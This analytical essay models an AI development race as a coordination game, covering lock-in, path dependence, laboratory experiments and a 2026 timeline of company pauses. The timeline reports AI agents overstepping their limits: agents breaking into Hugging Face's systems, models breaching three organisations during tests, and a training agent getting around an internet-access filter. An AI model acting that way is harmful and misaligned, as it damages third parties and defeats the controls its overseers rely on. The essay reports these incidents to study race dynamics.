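When an AI developer departs from its current policy, its leaders have usually decided to do so and announced it. They can also commit to the new policy for some time. The long-run theorems allow for none of this. (Deeper reasoning alone does not overturn the prediction, since Nax and Newton (2022), in *Deep and shallow thinking in the long run*, find that generalized risk-dominant outcomes still emerge when players differ in how far they reason about others.)

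Commitment makes departures last longer, so they are more likely to overlap. Suppose each of five racing laboratories begins a pause in 2.5 per cent of quarterly periods, or about once in ten years. If every pause lasts one quarter, the expected wait until three laboratories are pausing at once is about 6,600 periods. If pauses last a year on average, it is about 300. Longer departures also make restraint less stable. If the laboratories start out restraining and begin spells of racing at the same rate, the same increase in duration cuts the expected wait until two are racing at once from about 170 periods to about 40. The proportional effect is larger for all-race because leaving it requires three departures to coincide rather than two.

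A more serious problem for the theorems is that a single event, such as an accident, a new law or a public scandal, could lead several laboratories to hold back in the same quarter. Their mistakes would then not be independent, and multiplying the separate probabilities would greatly underestimate the chance of a switch between equilibria.

Suppose such a shock occurs in 5 per cent of periods, about once every five years, and leads each of the five actors to restrain with probability 0.6. The chance that at least three of them do so is

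10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ = 0.683.

Multiplying by the 0.05 chance of a shock gives a chance of 0.034 per period that the shock upsets all-race, or an expected wait of about 29 periods. With independent mistakes at a rate of 10 per cent, the wait was 117 periods. Yet with the shock, each actor departs from racing in only 3 per cent of periods (0.05 × 0.6). If actors departed independently at that rate, the wait would be about 3,900 periods.

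As in the earlier calculations, three actors showing restraint may not be enough if all five reconsider at once. But even if four must move together, the wait is only about 59 periods, compared with 2,200 when each actor independently has a 10 per cent chance of making a mistake each period.

The shock also raises the chance that five racing actors leave the state in which all of them race over the periods in Gan's model, from 5 to 19 per cent within 6 quarters and from 18 to 55 per cent within 23 quarters (69 months). Nobody has measured how often such shocks occur or how strongly developers would respond, so these figures rest on assumed values and show only how much the chance depends on whether the actors' mistakes are independent.

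A shared shock, such as a rival's breakthrough or a war, might also lead several laboratories to race at once. If such shocks were as frequent and as strong as those that favour restraint, the actors would leave all-restrain after about 22 periods, and racing would account for 57 per cent of the long run instead of 90. If shocks that favour racing occurred in only 2 per cent of periods, restraint would account for 65 per cent.

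Making these shocks rarer does not restore the theorem's prediction. A single shock can upset either convention, so halving the frequency of both kinds doubles the average time each convention lasts and leaves the share of time spent in each unchanged. The difference between two mistakes and three, which favoured racing when mistakes were independent, now matters much less than which kind of shock is more common.

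A large enough shock might also change the game's payoffs. If an accident convinced every laboratory that racing was more dangerous than it had thought, each would expect less from racing, and restraint could become its best reply even while all its rivals were racing. The laboratories would then stop racing without anyone making a mistake, and might start again once the danger seemed to have passed.

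## Irreversible moves

The long-run theorems depend on actors being able to move back and forth between states such as racing and restraint. For example, an accident can frighten five laboratories into restraint, but its effect can fade, and they may be racing again a few years later. A disaster or a final victory, however, could end an AI race permanently. A state that no later move or mistake can undo is called a lock-in, or an absorbing state in mathematics.

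### Why the theorems need a way out

Bergin and Lipman describe the problem in terms of absorbing sets, which are sets of states that play never leaves once it enters. A state outside all of the smallest absorbing sets is transient, so it has probability zero in every stationary distribution.

Without mistakes, each convention in the dormitory is a separate absorbing set, but mistakes join all the states into a single one. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006) explain in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations* that the same is true of players who copy one another. If everyone races, no one is showing restraint for others to copy, so only a mistake can bring it back.

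Now suppose that laboratories can reach a lock-in by racing but not by restraining. If restraint has some chance of breaking down, all-restrain and all-race are both transient, and the only stationary distribution puts all of the time in the racing lock-in. A chain with finitely many states is certain to end up in one of its absorbing sets, so an unlimited run always ends in the racing lock-in, whatever the payoffs. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (2026) uses the same standard fact about absorbing sets to prove that players with different attitudes to risk must reach an equilibrium, though possibly one in which they keep choosing different actions.

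In the game in which mutual restraint is worth 10, restraint is both risk dominant and payoff dominant, but racing still wins eventually if it can become irreversible. With five laboratories and a mistake rate of 0.1, it takes four simultaneous mistakes to upset all-restrain and only one to upset all-race. If that many mistakes always cause a switch, the average wait is about 2,200 quarters to leave all-restrain and 2.4 quarters to leave all-race, so the laboratories restrain 99.9 per cent of the time. But if each quarter of racing carries a 10 per cent chance of lock-in, about one race in five will lock in before the laboratories turn back. Eventually one does, and play never returns to restraint.

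The payoffs still affect how long this takes. Starting from restraint, the laboratories in that game take an average of about 11,000 quarters, or 2,800 years, to reach the racing lock-in. With the payoffs of the running example, they take about 23 quarters, or six years. Lock-in is certain in both cases, but in the first it is too distant to be much of a concern.

In the theorems, the convention that prevails is the one that takes more mistakes to leave. A lock-in is the extreme case, because no number of mistakes is enough to leave it. Fudenberg and Imhof's treatment of Ellison's circle comes close to this. A single mistake can lead the players away from one convention but never from the risk-dominant one, so the share of time they spend in the risk-dominant convention approaches 100% as mistakes become rare. They could still leave it, however, if practically all of them erred at once.

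### Hellman's argument about nuclear war

The best-known argument of this kind concerns nuclear weapons. In *On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War* (1985), the electrical engineer Martin Hellman divides history into two states, armed defence and global war. The world entered global war in 1914 and 1939 and returned to armed defence in 1918 and 1945. He argues that now that nuclear weapons exist, we must assume the world could not return from another global war, which makes global war an absorbing state.

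Hellman compares deterrence to Russian roulette. With one bullet in six chambers, a player has a 97.4 per cent chance of being shot within 20 pulls of the trigger. Adding chambers only delays the death of a player who never stops. If the risk of war is q every year, the chance of n years without war is (1 − q)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows for any positive q. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding war is 37 per cent over a century and less than 1 per cent over five centuries.

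In a later essay, *Nuclear War*, Hellman argues that halving the arsenals would leave war just as inevitable, and that even abolishing the weapons would not be enough to prevent it, since people would still know how to build them.

The argument is sound for a constant risk. But Hellman also claims that it makes no difference if the probability varies with time, and this is wrong. Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989), in *The Probability of Nuclear War*, analysed a risk that shrinks from year to year. If it falls by the same proportion every year, the chance that war ever happens stays below 1, however high the risk was at the start. Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb, gave an example. If the risk is 1 per cent this year and each year's risk is 80 per cent of the previous year's, the yearly risks add up to

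1% + 0.8% + 0.64% + … = 5%.

The chance that war ever breaks out is then about 5 per cent, so lasting peace is by far the most likely outcome.

Avenhaus and colleagues also show that war remains certain if the risk falls every year but the percentage reduction shrinks at a constant rate. Suppose the risk starts at 1 per cent and falls by 20 per cent in the first year, 16 per cent in the second, 12.8 per cent in the third and so on. The risk then levels off at about 0.35 per cent a year, so Hellman's argument applies again. In general, peace has a chance of lasting forever only if the yearly risks have a finite sum.

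The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022), which reports Garwin's calculation, objects to the comparison with coin tosses because tosses are independent, while people learn from near misses. It argues that the risk of nuclear war was lower in 1963 because it had been so high during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. This is a good reason to doubt that the risk is constant, but it does not by itself refute Hellman. If the risk falls after every crisis and then climbs back to its old level, the sum of the yearly risks is still infinite.

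A war that is certain eventually may still be unlikely for a very long time. If the risk were 1 per cent in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, the yearly risks would add up to infinity, so war would be certain eventually. Yet it would take far longer than the present age of the universe for the chance of war to reach one half. The risk over the next few decades therefore matters much more than its long-run limit. In a later article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Hellman tried to bound the risk, ruling out 1 per cent a day as far too high and one in a million a year as too low.

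The same arithmetic applies to restraint among AI developers. Suppose five laboratories are all showing restraint, with the payoffs of the running example, and any switch to racing is final. At a mistake rate of 0.1, restraint has an 8.1 per cent chance of breaking down each quarter. If that chance stays constant, a race is certain eventually. If it falls steadily by 20 per cent a year, restraint has a 22 per cent chance of lasting forever. If the quarterly chance of breakdown also starts at the lower value for a mistake rate of 0.01, restraint has a 98 per cent chance of lasting forever.

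Monitoring and habit could make breakdowns in restraint rarer over time, but cheaper computing and more widely shared methods could make them more common. If they did, restraint would be even less secure than under a constant risk.

### Two lock-ins

Hellman's solution was to add a third state, called a "World Beyond War". It is also absorbing, because people have given up war so completely that neither of the other states can return. An AI race might likewise have two endings, one reached by racing and the other by restraint. The following derivation is an original illustration of that case, not a forecast.

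Four probabilities per quarter describe the game. When all actors restrain, they switch to racing with probability p, and restraint becomes permanent with probability g. When all race, they switch to restraint with probability p′, and the race ends with probability h, which puts them in the racing lock-in. At most one of these changes happens in a quarter.

Let X be the chance that play ends in the racing lock-in if it starts from all-race, and Y the same chance if it starts from all-restrain. From all-race, the next change is either completion or a switch to restraint, so

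X = h/(h + p′) + [p′/(h + p′)] Y.

From all-restrain, the racing lock-in is possible only if a switch to racing comes before restraint becomes permanent, so

Y = [p/(p + g)] X.

Putting the second equation into the first gives

X = h(p + g) / [h(p + g) + p′g],

and multiplying this by p/(p + g) gives Y. If g is zero, both X and Y equal 1, which is the case of a single lock-in.

For five laboratories with the payoffs of the running example and a mistake rate of 0.1, the waits of 12 and 117 quarters given earlier correspond to p = 0.081 and p′ = 0.0086. The table shows the results when both lock-ins are equally fast.

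| Chance of lock-in per quarter (h = g) | Average time to lock-in | Racing lock-in, starting from all-race | Racing lock-in, starting from all-restrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 years | 95.5% | 42.9% |
| 0.01 | 25 years | 91.4% | 81.4% |
| 0.001 | 250 years | 90.6% | 89.5% |

In the first row, the starting point matters a great deal. Laboratories that begin with restraint will more likely than not keep it forever, even though racing is risk dominant. In the last row, they switch about 15 times on average before either outcome locks in, so the starting point hardly matters. Both figures are then close to 90 per cent, the share of time spent racing under the theorem.

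When h and g both equal k, the gap between the two columns is exactly k/(k + p + p′). This gap is small only if mistakes can switch the convention many times before lock-in, so only then does risk dominance determine the outcome regardless of the starting point.

Rarer mistakes make this condition harder to meet. Under the theorem, laboratories with a mistake rate of 0.01 race 99 per cent of the time over an unlimited run. But if lock-in takes 25 years on average, laboratories that start with restraint become locked into racing only 9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent for those that start by racing.

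The two lock-ins also need not be equally fast. When both are slow, the odds of ending in the racing lock-in rather than the restraint lock-in approach ph to p′g. The values of p and p′ come from the long-run theorem, and in this example they favour racing by more than nine to one. That advantage would be cancelled if restraint became permanent ten times as fast as a race completes. With h = 0.001 and g = 0.01, the chance of ending in the racing lock-in is 52 per cent starting from all-race and 46 per cent starting from all-restrain.

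In the AI case, the difference may well go the other way. Suppose that whichever convention is in place at the end of Gan's takeoff period becomes permanent, and that the period lasts 18 months on average if laboratories race and 69 if they hold back. The chance that racing becomes permanent is then 98 per cent if all the laboratories start by racing and 64 per cent if they all start by holding back. Starting with restraint is not enough, because the longer takeoff period leaves more time for restraint to break down. At a mistake rate of 0.01, though, the 64 per cent falls to 2 per cent.

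These percentages measure how likely each kind of ending is, not how bad it would be. A race could end in a disaster that leaves nobody able to play. It could also end with a winner that uses its position to stop everyone else from taking risks, and someone who trusted that winner might not consider the racing lock-in the worse ending.

### Which AI moves can be undone

Pausing is the clearest example of a reversible move. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that has paused can resume development whenever it likes. They contrast this with another race they have studied, in which stopping is irreversible. A delayed release is also reversible, since the laboratory still has the system and can release it later.

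The reasons for treating other moves differently lie mostly in what the moves do, and nobody has measured how permanent their effects are.

| Move | Can the actor undo it? | What lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing training | Yes, by restarting | Lost time |
| Delaying a release | Yes, by releasing | Lost time |
| Releasing model weights | No, once others have copies | More actors can run and adapt the model |
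| Spreading know-how | No | More actors can build similar systems |
| Gaining a decisive lead | Perhaps, but it has no wish to | Rivals may be unable to catch up |
| Signing a binding agreement | Depends on whether parties can leave or evade it | Possibly permanent restraint |

Model weights are the numbers set during a system's training, and anyone who has them can run the system on suitable hardware. A laboratory that offers a model only through its own servers can switch it off, but once it publishes the weights, it cannot delete the copies on other people's machines.

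Know-how is even harder to withdraw, because it is in people's heads. The nuclear comparison is useful here because both Hellman and the essay in The Strategist stress that nobody can abolish the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons, although they disagree about almost everything else.

Both moves permanently change the game, but neither is a lock-in. After one laboratory has published its weights, all of them can still hold back on the next system. If the release allows a new developer to compete, however, the number of players rises. In the earlier game where one racer spoils restraint for everyone and mutual restraint is worth 10, restraint prevails among four laboratories under the logit rule, but racing prevails among five. One release could therefore change which convention the theory selects. A theorem that assumes the same game is repeated forever does not cover such a move.

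Racing also creates a risk that continues after a laboratory stops. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can pause the growth of its capability but cannot reduce it. The risk of disaster depends on how far the more capable firm is above the safety threshold, so it continues during a pause until safety work raises the threshold to that firm's level. Suppose the threshold rises at a quarter of the maximum speed of development. Two firms that start at the threshold and race for one year can decide to stop in a day, but they must then pause for three years before the danger has gone.

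Typical moves of restraint, such as pauses and delays, are easy to reverse, while racing often involves moves that aren't. A pause can also have a permanent effect if a rival uses the time to gain a lead that nobody can overcome, but that effect comes from the rival's racing.

Whether any lead would be that decisive is disputed. Rivals can copy published methods, hire away staff or spend more, and states may use force. Fudenberg and Koh cite two recent proposals for sustaining cooperation between the United States and China by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres. If such a threat is credible, a lead in AI is less final than it looks, at least while the leader depends on data centres that others can reach. Sabotage would not lock in an outcome either, because the owner could rebuild the data centres.

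A binding agreement is the main candidate for permanent restraint, but it need not be permanent. The United Nations treaty banning nuclear weapons entered into force in 2021, but according to the essay in The Strategist, none of the nine states with nuclear weapons was among its 86 signatories. An AI agreement that the leading developers did not join would leave p and p′ roughly unchanged.

Even an agreement with the right members might not last. Suppose the five laboratories of the running example sign one, it has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year, and a collapse returns them to ordinary restraint, which they can then lose or make binding again. Racing is now the only state they can never leave, so by Hellman's argument they must eventually end up there. But if h and g are both 0.1, this takes about 240 years on average from the signing of the first agreement. That much restraint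 would be worth having even if nothing else changed, and over 240 years much would change, including the payoffs.

It's also unclear whether laboratories could make such an agreement today. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter in 2026 asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace frontier AI. That suggests that adequate tools do not yet exist. If so, until somebody builds them, g is close to zero and a single lock-in is the more realistic case.

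### Many small rounds or one final move

The theorems have the best chance of applying if the AI race consists of many small rounds. Arguably it does, since developers produce one system after another, each a limited advance on the last, and can change their plans between systems. A lead from one round may disappear in the next. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the prospect of mutual racing later can give both firms a reason to hold back now. On this view, a bad round harms the developers but leaves them able to do better in later rounds.

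The race as a whole can still be irreversible even if individual rounds are reversible. One disaster is enough to end it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, disaster is certain in the long run if both firms race forever, because they move further and further above the safety threshold. If AI systems came to do most of the work of building their successors, one laboratory might also turn a small lead into a decisive one before the others could respond.

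Secrecy makes a final move more likely. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose internal systems stay hidden until deployment, and find that a longer lag makes it harder to sustain pacing. Suppose two laboratories advance together at half speed, and one secretly switches to full speed. If its work stays hidden for six months, it will be three months of full-speed development ahead when its rival first sees any sign of the change. With that lag, a race that nominally has ten rounds a year may give the laboratories only two chances a year to react to each other.

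The two views are compatible, since a long series of reversible rounds can end with an irreversible one. In the derivation, they differ over the size of h, the rate at which a race is completed. If racing laboratories switch to restraint at rate p′, they do so before the race is completed with probability p′/(p′ + h). At a mistake rate of 0.1, this probability exceeds one half only if a race would last at least 29 years on average. If it would last ten years, the chance is about one in four. The shared shocks considered earlier, which ended racing about once in 29 quarters, would raise that chance to 58 per cent. If the race is expected to end within a decade, such a shock or a deliberate agreement therefore offers more hope than independent mistakes.

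The assumption that h is constant may also be wrong. In Gan's main scenario, most of the danger comes near the end, so early racing is much less likely to be final than late racing. In the extreme case, every round is reversible until a fixed date, when whatever convention is in force becomes permanent. With p and p′ as before, laboratories that start with restraint have a 39 per cent chance of racing on that date if it comes after 6 quarters, and an 80 per cent chance if it comes after 23. For laboratories that start by racing, the chances are 96 and 92 per cent.

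A known date would also give the laboratories a reason to coordinate on restraint just before it. The players in the theorems would miss this reason because they respond only to current or recent play. Real laboratories might recognize it but not know the date, and if they can't tell which round will be the last, they can't safely race now and plan to hold back later.

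## How the starting point decides short play

A race that ends within a few years may leave too little time for mistakes to change the convention. In that case, the actors end up at the convention whose basin of attraction they start in. Economists call this history dependence, or path dependence.

With five laboratories and the payoffs of the running example, play settles at all-restrain if at least four laboratories restrain at the start, and at all-race if at most two do. If three restrain at the start, play could go either way.

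A group that starts at all-restrain and one that starts at all-race initially differ by 100 percentage points in their chance of racing. With a mistake rate of 0.1, this gap halves about every seven quarters and falls to 2 points after ten years. With a mistake rate of 0.01, it halves every 175 years and is still 96 points after ten years. Nobody has measured the mistake rate, so after a decade the starting point could have almost no effect or still decide almost everything.

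### Lock-in by small events

W. Brian Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed how chance at the start can decide which of two technologies wins. In his model, buyers arrive one at a time in random order. Half prefer one technology and half prefer the other, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it.

Suppose a buyer's own preference counts as much as a five-adopter lead. While neither technology leads by more than five, all buyers take their favourite and the lead drifts at random. Once one technology is six ahead, even buyers who prefer the other one choose it, so the lead can only grow. With these illustrative numbers, lock-in takes 36 buyers on average. If the first three buyers happen to share a preference, their technology has a 75 per cent chance of winning.

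The most famous example comes from Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Early typewriter makers arranged the keys to reduce jamming. Typists learned that layout, firms bought machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the layout firms already had, so it remained in use after jamming was no longer a problem. David believed that a rival keyboard, patented by August Dvorak in 1936, was much faster. He cited US Navy experiments in which the gain repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

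Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), arguing that the Navy's tests were badly controlled and that Dvorak himself may have been involved in them. They also cited a 1956 government study, which found that retraining typists on Dvorak's keyboard was no better than giving them more practice on QWERTY. If they are right, QWERTY has lasted as a convention but is not clearly worse than the alternative. Laboratory experiments provide better support for the claim that groups can get stuck with a clearly worse convention.

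### When the start matters for ever

Sandholm and Pauzner (1997), in *Evolution, Population Growth, and History Dependence*, repeat David's claim about the keyboard without testing it, but their result does not depend on that claim. They let the population grow in Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model. Mistakes continue at a constant rate, but each period's chance of a switch falls as the population grows. If those chances have a finite sum, as with Garwin's shrinking risks of nuclear war, switches eventually stop for good.

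How fast must the population grow? With a restraint threshold of 2/3 and a mistake rate of 0.1, their formulas give three cases for the population N after t periods:

| Growth of the population | What happens in the long run |
|---|---|
| Without limit, but slower than 1.07 ln t | Play switches for ever, but the chance of finding it at all-race approaches 100% |
| Between 1.07 ln t and 4.97 ln t | Play settles at all-race for good |
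| Faster than 4.97 ln t | Play settles for good, at either convention |

The last case requires only slow growth. With quarterly periods, a population of size 4.97 ln t would have about 18 members after ten years, 30 after a century and 41 after a thousand years. Sandholm and Pauzner also prove that when growth is at least logarithmic, the chance that play never leaves the basin it started in approaches 1 as mistakes become rare. They conclude that a convention often only has to be established first, and need not be the best or the safest.

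The number of leading AI developers is very unlikely to grow without limit, so the version of the result for a fixed group is more relevant here. In that version, mistakes become rarer over time, and the same three cases appear. For five actors with the running example's payoffs, either convention can last forever if the mistake rate falls faster than 1/√t. A rate that began at 10 per cent would have to be below 1 per cent after 100 periods, or 25 years, and keep falling. That is possible if the actors learn to monitor one another, but each new generation of AI systems could lead to new mistakes.

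Sandholm and Pauzner also consider a fixed group with a constant mistake rate over a limited time. If mistakes are rare enough, the group will very probably keep its first convention for any period that grows at most exponentially with the group's size. They regard this condition as easy to meet in most economic settings. It is harder to rely on for a group of five, because the theorem proves that a low enough mistake rate exists but doesn't give its value, and a rate of 0.1 is clearly too high.

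### Ten rounds in the laboratory

In 1990 John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published an experiment in which groups of 14 to 16 students repeatedly chose an effort level from 1 to 7 without communicating. In each round a student earned, in dollars,

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned $0.10. The game is a stag hunt with seven levels instead of two, and one low choice reduces everyone's earnings.

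The students' first choices varied widely, but within ten rounds 72 per cent were choosing the lowest effort, and it was the most common choice in every group (Crawford 1991, *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*).

Some groups then played a version in which effort cost nothing, and by the fifth round 96 per cent of the students chose the highest level. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84 per cent chose the lowest level within five rounds. The groups' success with free effort did not last once effort was costly again, although they may also have learned what to expect from their earlier failure. This is a reason to be cautious about predicting continued restraint from AI developers who currently give up little by holding back.

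A second experiment produced very different results. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1991), in *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games*, had groups of nine play a similar game in which payoffs depended on the median effort, so no single student could spoil a round. According to Crawford (1998), in *Traditional, Evolutionary, and Adaptive Approaches to Equilibrium Selection*, all 12 groups stayed almost exactly at their first-round median, usually for ten rounds. That median varied between groups and was usually below the best one.

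The economist Omar Al-Ubaydli offers an explanation for this other than pure history dependence. A group of cautious people may choose a low effort in every round because they are cautious, even if the first round has no influence on the later ones. Crawford thinks that the 12 out of 12 result may overstate history dependence, since the first median explains between 46 and 81 per cent of the variation in the last one.

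Group size also matters. In *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, Crawford (1997) observes that most people choose the higher effort in small groups but not in large ones. The arithmetic of the AI game in which one racer spoils restraint for everyone makes this reasonable. Suppose each laboratory believes that any given rival will restrain with probability 0.9. With two, three or four laboratories, the chance that all rivals restrain is 90, 81 or 73 per cent, above the 2/3 needed. With five it is 66 per cent, so all of them race. With 15 it is 23 per cent.

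### How early beliefs set

Crawford built a model to explain why the two experiments ended so differently. In the first round, each player's effort is a common average plus a personal deviation. From then on,

new effort = (1 − β) × own last effort + β × last group result + shock.

The group result is the lowest or the median effort, and β is the weight that players give to it. The shocks represent strategic uncertainty, which arises because players who have seen the same results still draw different conclusions about what the others will do next. As players get better at predicting one another, the shocks shrink. If the shocks shrink fast enough, the players converge on one effort level and never leave it.

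The level they reach depends on what happens before the uncertainty is gone. Crawford's approximation for the average final effort is

α + βμS,

where α is the average first effort and S adds up, over all rounds, how widely the players' efforts are spread. The number μ measures how far the group result typically lies from the average effort, in standard deviations. For the median it is 0, so there is no drift and the first round decides the result on average. For the lowest of 15 efforts it is −1.74. In the large groups of 1990 Crawford estimated α at 5.45 and β at 0.25, and thought that S was probably at least 10. The formula then gives 5.45 − 4.35 = 1.1, almost the lowest possible effort, even though the students began well above the middle of the scale.

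With five players, μ is −1.16, and the same values of α, β and S would give about 2.5. Real groups of five would probably have different values, so this shows only the direction of the effect.

Kandori, Mailath and Rob's approach differs from Crawford's in assuming that players make mistakes with the same probability for ever, so no convention is final. In Crawford's model the uncertainty dies out, and his estimates from the experiments favour that assumption. A long-run analysis of the same games correctly predicts the lowest effort when payoffs depend on the group's minimum effort, but it makes the number of players irrelevant and allows every effort level when payoffs depend on the median. It therefore does not account for the two things that mattered most over ten rounds, the group's size and its starting point.

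If one reckless AI laboratory can spoil the benefits of restraint for all, developers who start with good intentions may still abandon restraint, because they can come to doubt one another before they have learned to trust. They would have less time to drift away from restraint if they could remove those doubts quickly, for example by letting rivals inspect their work.

### Races played by people and by language models

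Two experiments from 2026 resemble an AI race more closely. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each company chose either safe development, which moved it forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then ended with probability 0.2 after each round. The company in front won a prize of 100, but a winner that had made unsafe choices could lose everything it had earned. The chance of this loss rose with the winner's share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

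In each round, unsafe development earns 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, while safe development earns 1 against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one. Unsafe development earns more whatever the rival does, so the round is not a stag hunt. The danger enters only at the end of the race. The experiment can show how people respond to a rival over a few rounds, but not which of two conventions they would select in a stag hunt.

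Both hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered failed. People were about equally unsafe when the maximum risk was 60 per cent and when it was 90, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The paper's title overstates the evidence that falling behind drives unsafe development, which comes from a later exploratory analysis. After a round in which both companies had been safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This estimate is only just significant when the analysis includes the player's first choice (p = 0.048), and not significant without it (p = 0.113). For players who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, the estimate has the opposite sign.

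The rival's last move was a much more reliable predictor. If two players were level and the first had just played safe, an unsafe move by the second raised by 80 to 90 per cent the odds that the first would turn unsafe. People who were unsafe in the first round also tended to be unsafe later. Both patterns fit the idea that early moves shape the rest of a race, but Fernández Domingos and Han caution that they are associations and not proven causes.

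Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same two-player race as the human players. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time. The models varied widely, from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

The effect of falling behind also varied with the model and its instructions. In races of three to five players, GPT-5-nano was unsafe in 20 per cent of its choices when leading and 33 per cent when last. When its instructions described a risk-loving executive, it was unsafe more often in the lead (63 per cent) than in last place (50 per cent). GPT-5.4-nano chose unsafe development about 85 per cent of the time in any position unless its instructions gave it a character. Pham and colleagues point out that an unsafe player is more likely to be in the lead because it moves faster, which makes these comparisons hard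 to interpret.

### Where the AI race starts

In 2026, several AI companies paused some of their work or promised new safeguards, which gives some idea of which convention they are closer to. But nothing that year was a first round in the sense of these experiments, because the companies had been competing since long before then.

The starting point of the AI race includes a move away from restraint, since Anthropic dropped its pledge in February to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A player in a stag hunt who expects the others to race would make the same choice, but so would a player in a prisoner's dilemma.

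Accidents came next. In July OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

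Both companies then held back part of their work. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause, announced on 18 August, in some of the training of OpenAI's latest models. The company kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic (2026) wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

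On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. ANI (2026) reports in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match that step, and that Musk wrote that Amodei was right. But ETV Bharat (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, while pointing to a delay that Meta had imposed on itself.

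OpenAI stopped again later that month, after an agent in training got around a filter on its internet access. The pause covered all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). The company also shelved a model planned for October, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

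On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The voluntary agreement covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). It set no limit on the pace of development. On 4 October, Trump chose Jay Clayton to head a new “Super Intelligence Force” (Gizmodo, 2026, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar*).

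Altman's promise is the best evidence that restraint by one company led others to restrain, because he explicitly matched a commitment that Anthropic had made alone. But the commitment was to let evaluators in, which a company can do while developing at full speed, and whether to believe such promises is a separate question. The August pauses are harder to interpret. Anthropic reported its pause less than two weeks after OpenAI announced one, but each company had just had a serious accident of its own, so they may have been responding to those accidents and not to each other. OpenAI's September pause also followed an incident in its own training.

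The other companies didn't stop when OpenAI did, either. Google announced a new leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, as 9to5Google (2026) reported in *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*. Google had probably been preparing the model for months, so the announcement doesn't prove that it ignored OpenAI's pause. We can learn little from a few days about whether one company follows another.

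The record is also much shorter than it looks, because a period in the worked examples is a quarter of a year, so everything from July to September counts as one round. Suppose a second company pauses within a month of the first 50 per cent of the time if companies copy one another, and 30 per cent of the time if they only react to similar accidents. Observing one such pair of pauses multiplies the odds in favour of copying by only about 1.7. It would take six in a row to multiply the odds by 20.

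On this evidence, the companies seem closer to all-race than to all-restrain. Most of the pauses were partial and lasted weeks, and new models kept appearing. The running example requires four of the five companies to hold back, and nothing in the 2026 record comes near that. Fewer would be enough if restraint is less risky than the running example assumes. In the game where mutual restraint is worth 10, two companies holding back at the same time could lead the other three to follow.

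## Reasons for risk dominance that need no long run

The long-run theorems do not apply to a race that ends within a few years. But a laboratory that chooses only once still has to guess what its rivals will do. Some theories of how deliberate players guess also predict the risk-dominant action, while others predict the better equilibrium.

### Slightly different estimates of the danger

*Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) studies games in which each player sees the payoffs with a small private error. It proves that as the errors shrink towards zero, two players with two actions each must choose the risk-dominant action. The proof does not require players to repeat the game or make mistakes, only that they rule out bad strategies and expect each other to do the same.

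In the running example, let k be the harm a laboratory expects to do to itself by racing. A laboratory that races earns 4 − k if the other restrains and 3 − k if the other races, while one that restrains still earns 4 or 0, respectively. Setting k to 1 gives the usual payoffs of 3 and 2 for racing. If k is below 0, so that racing has some benefit the table leaves out, a laboratory should race whatever the other does. If k is above 3, it should restrain whatever the other does. If k is between 0 and 3, both conventions are equilibria.

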